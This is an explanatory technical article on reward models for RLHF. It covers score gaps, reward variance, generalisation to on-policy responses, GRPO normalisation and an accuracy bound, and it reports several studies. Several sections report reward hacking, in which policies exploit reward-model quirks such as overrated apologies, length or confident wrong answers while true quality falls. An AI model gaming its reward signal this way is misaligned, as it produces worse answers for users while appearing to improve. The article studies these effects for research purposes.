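# Generalisation and discrimination in reward models for language models, and the use of margins in training them

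## What a reward model must do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where no program can check whether an answer is good, for instance whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. RLHF relies on a second model, the reward model, which scores a response to a prompt with a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. This adjustment uses only the reward model's scores, not human judgements directly.

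A reward model needs two abilities, generalisation and discrimination. Generalisation means ranking responses correctly on prompts or responses unlike those in the training data. Discrimination means scoring better responses clearly above worse ones, even when they are close in quality. A reward model can have either ability without the other because of how developers train it and what they use it for.

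### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The data consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that annotators often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of its examples, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The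 annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the greater length or the note of caution. A reward model has to learn from many such pairs which features matter.

The labels are also noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among labellers at OpenAI.

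To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number. They fit it with a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The formula gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so the usual step is to write each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of i's score then gives

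P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Maximising the probability of all the labels together is the same as maximising the sum of its logarithms, or minimising the average over preference pairs of

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

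This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, the score gap, so adding the same constant to both does not change it, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the preference data give no basis for comparing a 5 on one prompt with a 3 on another. In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, only reward differences are identifiable.

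The formula converts the size of the gap into the probability that a judge prefers the first response. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.01 gives 50.25%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The loss at these gaps is 0.693, 0.688 and 0.127. The slope of the loss, which sets how strongly training pushes for a wider gap, falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.12 at a gap of 2. The Bradley–Terry loss thus favours wide gaps, but only weakly once the order is clearly right. Margin-based losses subtract an amount from the gap before applying σ, so the push stays strong at wider gaps.

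Developers mostly judge a finished reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs that it puts in the right order, whatever the size of the gap between the two scores. Guessing gives 50%. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum on held-out pairs at 60–75%. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% for the best models on the benchmark RewardBench and 84% on its successor. These figures are not directly comparable, because the older ones come from the labels of ordinary annotators, who disagree with one another, and the newer ones come from purpose-built tests. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that high benchmark scores do not mean reward modelling is solved. Lambert and Calandra likewise object that developers tend to assume that reward-model accuracy, the score during training and the usefulness of the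 final policy rise together, when nothing guarantees that they do.

### Training the policy on the scores

The third step usually uses a policy-gradient algorithm. For each prompt, the policy samples one or more responses, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that score above a baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable, in proportion to the score's distance from the baseline. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the baseline for a response is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another common variant, subtracts the average score of all the responses to the prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of their scores.

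Left to itself, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Most RLHF set-ups therefore include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning:

KL = average, over the policy's own responses, of [log probability under the policy − log probability under the reference model]

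The value is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. The algorithm maximises the average score minus λ times the KL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/λ). The effect of a score gap therefore depends on its size relative to λ, so the same gap can change the policy greatly if λ is small and hardly at all if λ is large.

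*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this penalty to language models, used it partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Wang and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest.

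### Why the scores must hold on unfamiliar responses

The preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes during training. Its early responses resemble those the annotators saw, but later ones may be longer, more confident or differently formatted, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the distribution its training data came from and on the optimised policy's outputs.

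The drift does more harm because the algorithm favours whatever scores highly, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Any kind of response that the reward model overrates will therefore become more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A quirk like that might slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, but a policy in training can easily raise its reward by producing apologies.

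In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar responses. They trained one reward model only on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and another only on responses sampled from the policy they meant to train, a model of 2.8 billion parameters. (Responses sampled from the policy in training are called on-policy, and all others off-policy.) The first reward model ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of on-policy pairs. The second ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of on-policy pairs correctly. A benchmark built from off-policy responses would have ranked the first model higher, although the second was better at judging the policy's responses. Even 66% is modest, probably because two samples from one policy tend to be closer in quality than two responses from different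 sources.

Early evidence of how such errors affect a policy comes from the GPT-3 generation of models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout training. This would have required far too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score.

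The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking: the point in training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

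The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and optimisation beyond that point is wasted or harmful. The KL for best-of-N depends only on N, as log N − (N − 1)/N, so the researchers could test the curve's predictions at larger N. They chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

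Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the samples' shift out of the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better among the training pairs, the proxy learns that length is good. The policy then writes ever longer answers, and at some point the extra length stops helping while the proxy score keeps rising. Label noise cannot explain the fall, because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred. Random error in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under the simple assumptions Gao and colleagues analyse, it would not make the gold score fall.

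Later work has found the same pattern in other set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

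The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but it does not improve the reward model's judgement of the outputs the policy drifts towards. This fits the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which the penalty acted like early stopping and the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The reward model needs data on these outputs to judge them better. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives theoretical support for collecting preference data closer to the policy's own outputs.

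### Why the scores must also differ

A reward model that ranked every kind of response perfectly would avoid all these problems, but it could still train a policy poorly. The policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own samples. If four responses to a prompt all score 0.7, each score equals the baseline, so the scores don't change the policy, even if the responses differ greatly in quality. If the scores differ only slightly, they change the policy only slightly. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance, meaning little spread in the scores of the responses a policy is likely to produce, makes training slow however accurate the reward model is.

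"Discrimination" covers several properties, and a reward model can have some without the others. One is ranking two responses correctly when they are close in quality. Another is the size of the gap between the scores of a better response and a worse one, which accuracy doesn't measure. People may also expect a discriminating model to give equally good responses the same score, a property called specificity.

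Papers use "discrimination" and related terms for different properties. Viswanathan and colleagues define "discriminative ability" as the probability that the better of two unequal responses gets the higher score. This basic measure depends only on the order of the scores, but they also use a version that counts a pair only if the gap between scores exceeds a set tolerance, so it also depends on the size of the gap. They measure specificity separately and show that the formal definition of accuracy, which includes ties, combines it with discriminative ability. Wang and colleagues write about distinguishing subtle differences between responses, including responses from outside the training distribution, so their usage covers part of generalisation. Razin and colleagues use "separates" to describe the size of the gaps between scores. A claim that a method "improves discrimination" is hard to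 assess without knowing which property the researchers measured.

### One prompt, two reward models

An invented example shows how a reward model can have one of the two abilities without the other. A user asks why ice floats, and the policy can give four responses. A is correct and clear, B is correct but muddled, and C is half right. D is long, confident and wrong, with invented references. Their true quality scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

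The narrow model orders responses correctly on every prompt, with gaps of 0.01 between scores. The wide model leaves gaps of 2 between familiar kinds of response, but its training pairs contained nothing like D, and it scores D too highly because D is long and confident. The "push" in the table is the RLOO quantity, a response's score minus the average score of the other three.

| Response | True quality | Narrow model: score | Narrow model: push | Wide model: score | Wide model: push |
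|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | +0.020 | 4 | +1.33 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | +0.007 | 2 | −1.33 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | −0.007 | 0 | −4.00 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −0.020 | 6 | +4.00 |

Suppose first that the policy never produces D. Both models then have an accuracy of 100%, but the wide model's pushes are 200 times as strong, so anyone who watched only the start of training would prefer it.

If the policy now produces all four responses equally often, the wide model's accuracy on the six possible pairs drops to 50%, and it pushes the worst response up the most. It also pushes B down, because D has raised the average score. If each response has its own adjustable weight in the policy, a small training step changes average true quality in proportion to the sum, over the four responses, of (quality − average quality) × (score − average score). That sum is +0.05 for the narrow model and −2 for the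 wide one, so the wide model lowers average true quality 40 times as fast as the narrow model raises it.

Longer training does not solve the problem with either model. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the ideal result of training under the narrow model raises A's probability from 25% to 29% and lowers D's from 25% to 21%, and average quality rises only from 1.5 to 1.62. Under the wide model, D ends up with almost all the probability. This would happen even if the reference model produced D only once in a million responses, because D's 2-point advantage over A multiplies the odds of D relative to A by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

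With best-of-N sampling, however, the narrow model always selects the best response available, because only the highest score matters and a gap of 0.01 is enough. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. The wide model selects D whenever D is among the samples.

The narrow model's problem is partly one of scale. Multiplying its scores by 200 widens the gaps to 2, which is why Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale does not help a reward model whose scores range widely over all conceivable responses but lie 0.01 apart on the ones the policy gives. GRPO would widen those gaps, because it divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. It would equally widen gaps of 0.01 that reflect no difference in quality, a problem the example avoids only by assuming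 that the narrow model is never wrong. Rescaling does not help the wide model, since D keeps the highest score whatever positive number multiplies the scores. The wide model needs preference pairs that contain responses like D, or a training method that generalises to them.

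## An accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly

In the ice example, the narrow model ranked every response correctly but hardly changed the policy. Several groups had found that more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies, and Razin and colleagues attribute such failures to low reward variance. Their experiments support this explanation well for the reward model's own score and less well for true quality, and the effect depends partly on the training algorithm.

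### Reward variance and score gaps

For one prompt, let r(y) be the score of response y, and μ the average score of the policy's responses. The reward variance is the average squared distance from μ, where E stands for an average over responses sampled from the policy:

reward variance = E[(r(y) − μ)²]

The same number describes score gaps. Suppose the policy produces two responses, y and y′, independently. Their score gap is (r(y) − μ) − (r(y′) − μ), and its square is

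(r(y) − μ)² + (r(y′) − μ)² − 2(r(y) − μ)(r(y′) − μ)

Each of the two squared terms averages to the reward variance. The product averages to zero because the responses are independent. The mean squared gap is therefore twice the reward variance, or

reward variance = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

If the policy gives the four responses about ice equally often, the reward variance is 0.000125 for the narrow model and 5 for the wide one. The wide model's variance is 40,000 times larger because its gaps between scores are 200 times larger, and variance grows with the square of the gap. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, so a reward model with perfect accuracy can have almost any variance.

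The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A response that the policy almost never produces adds almost nothing to the variance, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

### Why low variance slows training

The simplest case is a tabular policy, which stores a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for every possible response to every prompt. A response's probability π(y) is proportional to e raised to its logit. Training moves the logits in the direction that raises the average score fastest. The slope of the average score with respect to the logit of y is

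π(y) × (r(y) − μ)

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squares of these slopes. Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this sum is at most the average of (r(y) − μ)², which is the reward variance. The gradient's length is therefore at most the square root of the reward variance. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, no small change to the policy raises the average score by much. An unlikely response may score far higher, but its slope is small because its probability is small.

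Real language models write token by token and use the same parameters for every response. Earlier work by Razin and others had shown that the gradient vanishes at low variance in these models too. A small gradient at the start would matter little if it soon grew, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink with the variance, which stops the gradient from growing quickly. This leads to their Theorem 1. For the average reward to rise by a chosen amount,

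training time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average runs over the training prompts, and the variance is that of the initial policy. The reward can be the reward model's score or true quality. The factor C depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the sensitivity of the policy's outputs to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. For tabular policies, the proofs use a bound with a power of −1/2, so the same cut raises the minimum about 32-fold.

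Theorem 1 gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The policy's outputs could become much more sensitive to its parameters during training, which would weaken the bound. Razin and colleagues rely on their experiments to argue that this doesn't happen in practice. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning models, adds a guarantee in the other direction. With REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the reward model's score, so the responses themselves may not be better.

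### Perfect order, slow progress

Theorem 2 compares two reward models for the same initial policy. The comparison requires both upper and lower bounds on training time. Such bounds are hard to prove for neural networks, so Theorems 2 and 3 assume a tabular policy.

One reward model in Theorem 2 ranks every response correctly, but its scores all lie between 0 and 1/T, where T can be any large number. The variance of its scores is at most 1/T², so the time needed to improve true quality grows at least in proportion to T. The other reward model gives a score of 1 to a single good response and low scores to everything else, in the wrong order. It correctly ranks only pairs that contain the good response and a worse one, so its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, which is practically zero for a language model. Training with it is still fast if the KL penalty is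 weak and the initial policy produces the good response reasonably often.

The inaccurate model trains the policy well because it gives its highest score to a good response. Which response scores highest determines where the policy ends up, but has almost no effect on accuracy over all pairs. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accurate reward models are bad for training. The full version of their theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, with a reward model that trains the policy slowly at one level and a reward model that trains it quickly at the other. They expect accuracy to matter more as training goes on, because less accurate models are usually more prone to reward hacking.

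Theorem 3 shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose P and Q are excellent responses to a prompt. The P model scores P at 1 and everything else at −1, while the Q model scores Q at 1 and everything else at −1. A policy that sometimes writes P but almost never Q improves quickly under the P model. Under the Q model, nearly all its samples score −1, so the policy can take arbitrarily long to improve. The reverse holds for a policy that starts with the same average quality but sometimes writes Q and almost never P.

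### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. In place of human judgement, they used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to label the preference pairs, and they treated its scores as the measure of true quality.

The researchers trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The share of prompts with on-policy pairs was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and the other prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses. The researchers made a sixth, "compressed" reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This leaves the order of each prompt's responses unchanged, so the compressed model has perfect accuracy.

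The researchers put the reward models on a common scale by subtracting each model's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. Each model's scores then have a total variance of 1, so the reward variances below show roughly what share of that variance lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and doesn't help the policy choose a response. If the researchers had compressed the scores equally on every prompt, the rescaling would have undone the compression.

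| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

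The policy was then trained with RLOO for six epochs, with two sampled responses per prompt. True quality rose much more slowly under the compressed model than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the rise in the reward model's own score and 0.834 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with the rise in true quality, at −0.283 on-policy and −0.507 off-policy. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with that rise, at 0.940.

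These correlations rest on only six reward models. The compressed model has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance by design, which helps make the correlations for accuracy negative. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so we cannot tell from those five which of the two helped. Only the comparison between ArmoRM and its compressed version separates their effects.

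Four reruns with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results for true quality:

| Set-up | Variance and own score | Variance and true quality | Variance with accuracy, and true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model in place of ArmoRM | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
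| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |

Variance predicts how fast a reward model's own score rises, but on its own it predicts true quality poorly in all four reruns. The combined measure predicts true quality better in each rerun, although only slightly better after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. In that rerun, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little.

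In the last rerun, the researchers divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, which gave every model the same average variance. Yet the variances on the original scale still predicted the rise in the model's own score, so a low average cannot fully explain the slow training. The distribution of variance across prompts may matter too, since the compressed model still gives the policy almost nothing to learn from on half of them.

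The advantage of high variance came early in training. In longer runs with the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and sometimes fell, as in other cases of reward hacking. This was especially likely with reward models that had high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy. Policies trained with the accurate reward models also reached a given level of true quality at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy.

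### When high variance does not help

Razin and colleagues ran a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B after two epochs, including a repeat with GRPO in place of RLOO.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Rise in own score (RLOO) | Rise in true quality (RLOO) | Rise in true quality (GRPO) |
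|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it gave always rose the most. It was also the least accurate. With RLOO, it never produced the largest rise in true quality, and for Pythia-1B it produced the smallest. The source of the variance therefore matters as well as its size.

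The best reward model differed between policies, as Theorem 3 would suggest. RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised true quality the most for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, but the least for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

Variance at the start of training can also be a misleading guide to training speed because it may not last. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, analyses a policy that can give an excellent response with a true quality of 1, a mediocre one at 0.8, or bad ones at −1. At first the policy gives the mediocre response far more often than the excellent one. Training on true quality then moves almost all the probability to the mediocre response, so the scores of the policy's samples become nearly identical, the gradient vanishes and progress stalls. A reward model that wrongly scores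 the mediocre response at −1 has lower variance at the start than true quality does, but it avoids the stall, and the policy reaches the excellent response sooner.

### Whether the scale of the scores matters

Multiplying every reward by a constant c multiplies the reward variance by c² without adding any information. Razin and colleagues rescaled the rewards in preliminary experiments, and the trends did not change, which suggests that variance alone does not determine how fast a policy trains. They point out that when the variance is low, sampling noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling amplifies that noise too.

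The optimiser may be another reason. The experiments used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This cancels most of the effect of scaling all the scores uniformly, although scaling still changes their strength relative to the KL penalty. Theorem 1 assumes plain gradient steps, so it doesn't account for this.

GRPO removes the scale separately for each prompt. If the responses in a group have scores rᵢ with mean m and standard deviation s, the push on response i is

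(rᵢ − m) / s

Now multiply all the scores for that prompt by a positive constant c and add any constant b. The mean becomes cm + b and the standard deviation becomes cs, so the push is

(crᵢ + b − cm − b) / (cs) = (rᵢ − m) / s

Both constants cancel, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about multipliers shared by all responses to a prompt. It adds that dividing by the standard deviation generally makes GRPO's expected update differ from the gradient of the average score, the gradient in Theorem 1. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division is the step that changes the objective. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the scale still affects its pushes.

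Implementations usually add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is only approximate. If that constant is 0.0001 and s is 0.0005, the push is 83% of its full size. The multiplier also fails to cancel if the software subtracts the KL penalty from the scores before dividing, because it scales the scores but not the penalty.

Apart from these limits, GRPO should give a policy the same pushes from the compressed model as from ArmoRM, because the factor of 0.001 cancels on every prompt where it applies. Most of the compressed model's disadvantage should then disappear. With two responses per prompt, as in the Pythia experiment, RLOO's push on the better-scoring response equals the score gap. If s is the population standard deviation, GRPO's push is +1 for that response and −1 for the other, whatever the gap, so the reward model affects training only through the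 order of the scores.

The paper's GRPO appendix does not test this prediction, since it covers only the four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B's own score again rose the most for all three policies. This is not evidence that large gaps speed up GRPO, because the same change in a policy raises the average score more when the scores are further apart. The results for true quality don't show an advantage for high variance either. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance raised it the most, and for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B the four reward models gave similar results, from 0.274 to 0.290. The appendix does support Theorem 3, because the best reward model again varied with the policy.

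Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback when small gaps are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread comes from the error, and division enlarges it to the same size as a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result for GRPO, in which the minimum error in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

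In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, training with a Bradley–Terry reward model gave better and more varied responses without division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences in quality are ten times as large in the first group, but GRPO gives both groups similar updates because of the division. In a diagnostic run, scores rose faster and peaked higher without it.

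*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents received an extra reward for prediction. The division cancelled the coefficient meant to keep this reward small, and training collapsed even when the researchers gradually lowered the coefficient.

Leaving out the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, 0% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% with standard GRPO, and its average accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

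### What benchmark accuracy predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the final responses, both in best-of-N sampling and in reinforcement learning. On most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

In the best-of-N test, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses per prompt, sampled from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open instruction-tuned model. The tasks included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. A close link makes sense because best-of-N uses only the order in which a reward model ranks the responses.

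The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another policy-gradient algorithm. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained. This may be because the researchers reported the best checkpoint across various training settings, which would hide many differences in speed.

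Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a Tulu policy. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different distribution of prompts. Some of the benchmark's highest-scoring reward models failed in this way. Low reward variance on the policy's responses may be one cause, but a mismatched reward model may also rank those responses badly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and data, instead of using the finished reward model.

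Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link when they trained four policies with 13 public reward models each, again using ArmoRM to measure true quality. A reward model's accuracy on the policy's training prompts correlated with the rise in true quality at below 0.4, and in some cases negatively. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with that rise.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RM-Gemma-2B produced the second-largest rise, 0.329, although it had helped Pythia-1B least under RLOO. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, measured against ArmoRM's labels, was only 39%. The most accurate reward model, at 74%, produced a smaller rise of 0.268.

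Another reward model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, ranked 83% of the examples from the training prompts correctly. It raised the true quality of the policy OLMo-2-1B more than any of the other 12 reward models did. But it lowered the true quality of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.9 points, while the others raised it by 0.35 to 0.46.

Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better guide by ignoring errors that should do little harm. If a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one but scores the worse one below the policy's current average, training will usually make the worse response less likely anyway. Their "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count such errors, usually predicted the rise in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that rise also stayed below 0.4.

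## An accuracy bound with separate terms for score gaps and data coverage

Score gaps affect both how fast a finished reward model trains a policy and whether the reward model learns to rank responses correctly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a two-term lower bound on a reward model's accuracy. One term depends on how far apart the true scores of the test responses are. The other depends on how well the training pairs cover the differences between those responses, so it is a condition for generalisation.

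### What counts as a true score

The bound compares the learned scores with target scores, which come from the preference data. For one prompt, let p₊(y) be the probability that the chosen response in a pair is y, and p₋(y) the probability that the rejected response is y. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, Bradley–Terry training on unlimited data recovers

r(y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

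up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose response A makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, while B makes up 20% of the chosen and 60% of the rejected. Their scores are log 3 and −log 3, or about 1.1 and −1.1. The gap is 2.2, which matches the 90% of direct comparisons that A wins.

A true gap in this sense measures how consistently the data favour one response. It doesn't necessarily measure how much better that response is, because annotators can agree almost unanimously about a small difference.

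Some preference data fit no set of scores. If annotators usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any set of scores gets at least one of these preferences wrong. Training then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the data, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The bound assumes that the data fit a set of scores and that the reward model can represent those scores. A longer version drops the assumption about the reward model and adds terms for the misfit.

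### When an error leaves the order unchanged

The proof starts from a simple fact about signs, the order-preservation lemma. A reward model ranks a pair correctly if

|learned gap − true gap| ≤ |true gap|

Suppose the true gap is 2 and the learned gap is off by at most 1.5. The learned gap then lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the order is right. If the true gap is 0.2, the same error allows anything from −1.3 to 1.7, and the reward model may reverse the pair. (An error exactly as large as the true gap can produce a tie, so strictly the error has to be a little smaller.)

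The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a true gap of 0.2 and a learned gap of 5, the error is 4.8, yet the order is right. The share of test pairs that meet the condition is therefore a lower bound on accuracy. If four pairs have true gaps of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and each learned gap is off by 0.6, the lemma guarantees the order of the last two. The reward model may also order the first two correctly if it overestimates their gaps.

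### Connectivity

The size of the errors depends on which pairs the training data contain. Suppose an annotator compares the four responses about ice only in the pairs A–B and C–D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the score gap in either pair, so the training loss stays the same, but D may now outrank A. More labels on those two pairs would not prevent this.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs rule out such changes. Take two reward models f and g that training could produce, and let d(y) = f(y) − g(y) be their disagreement about response y. Then

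connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of E[(d(y) − d(y′))²] / Var[d(y)]

The numerator is the mean squared disagreement about the score gaps of the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of the disagreement over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If two reward models agree on nearly all the training gaps but score the test responses very differently, connectivity is low, and the training data can't show which model is right.

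Connectivity is easy to calculate for a single prompt when every response has a separate score. The table gives it for the ice example, assuming that the compared pairs appear equally often and that the test weights all four responses equally.

| Pairs compared | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 2.67 |
| A with each of the others | 1.33 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.78 |
| A–B and C–D | 0 |

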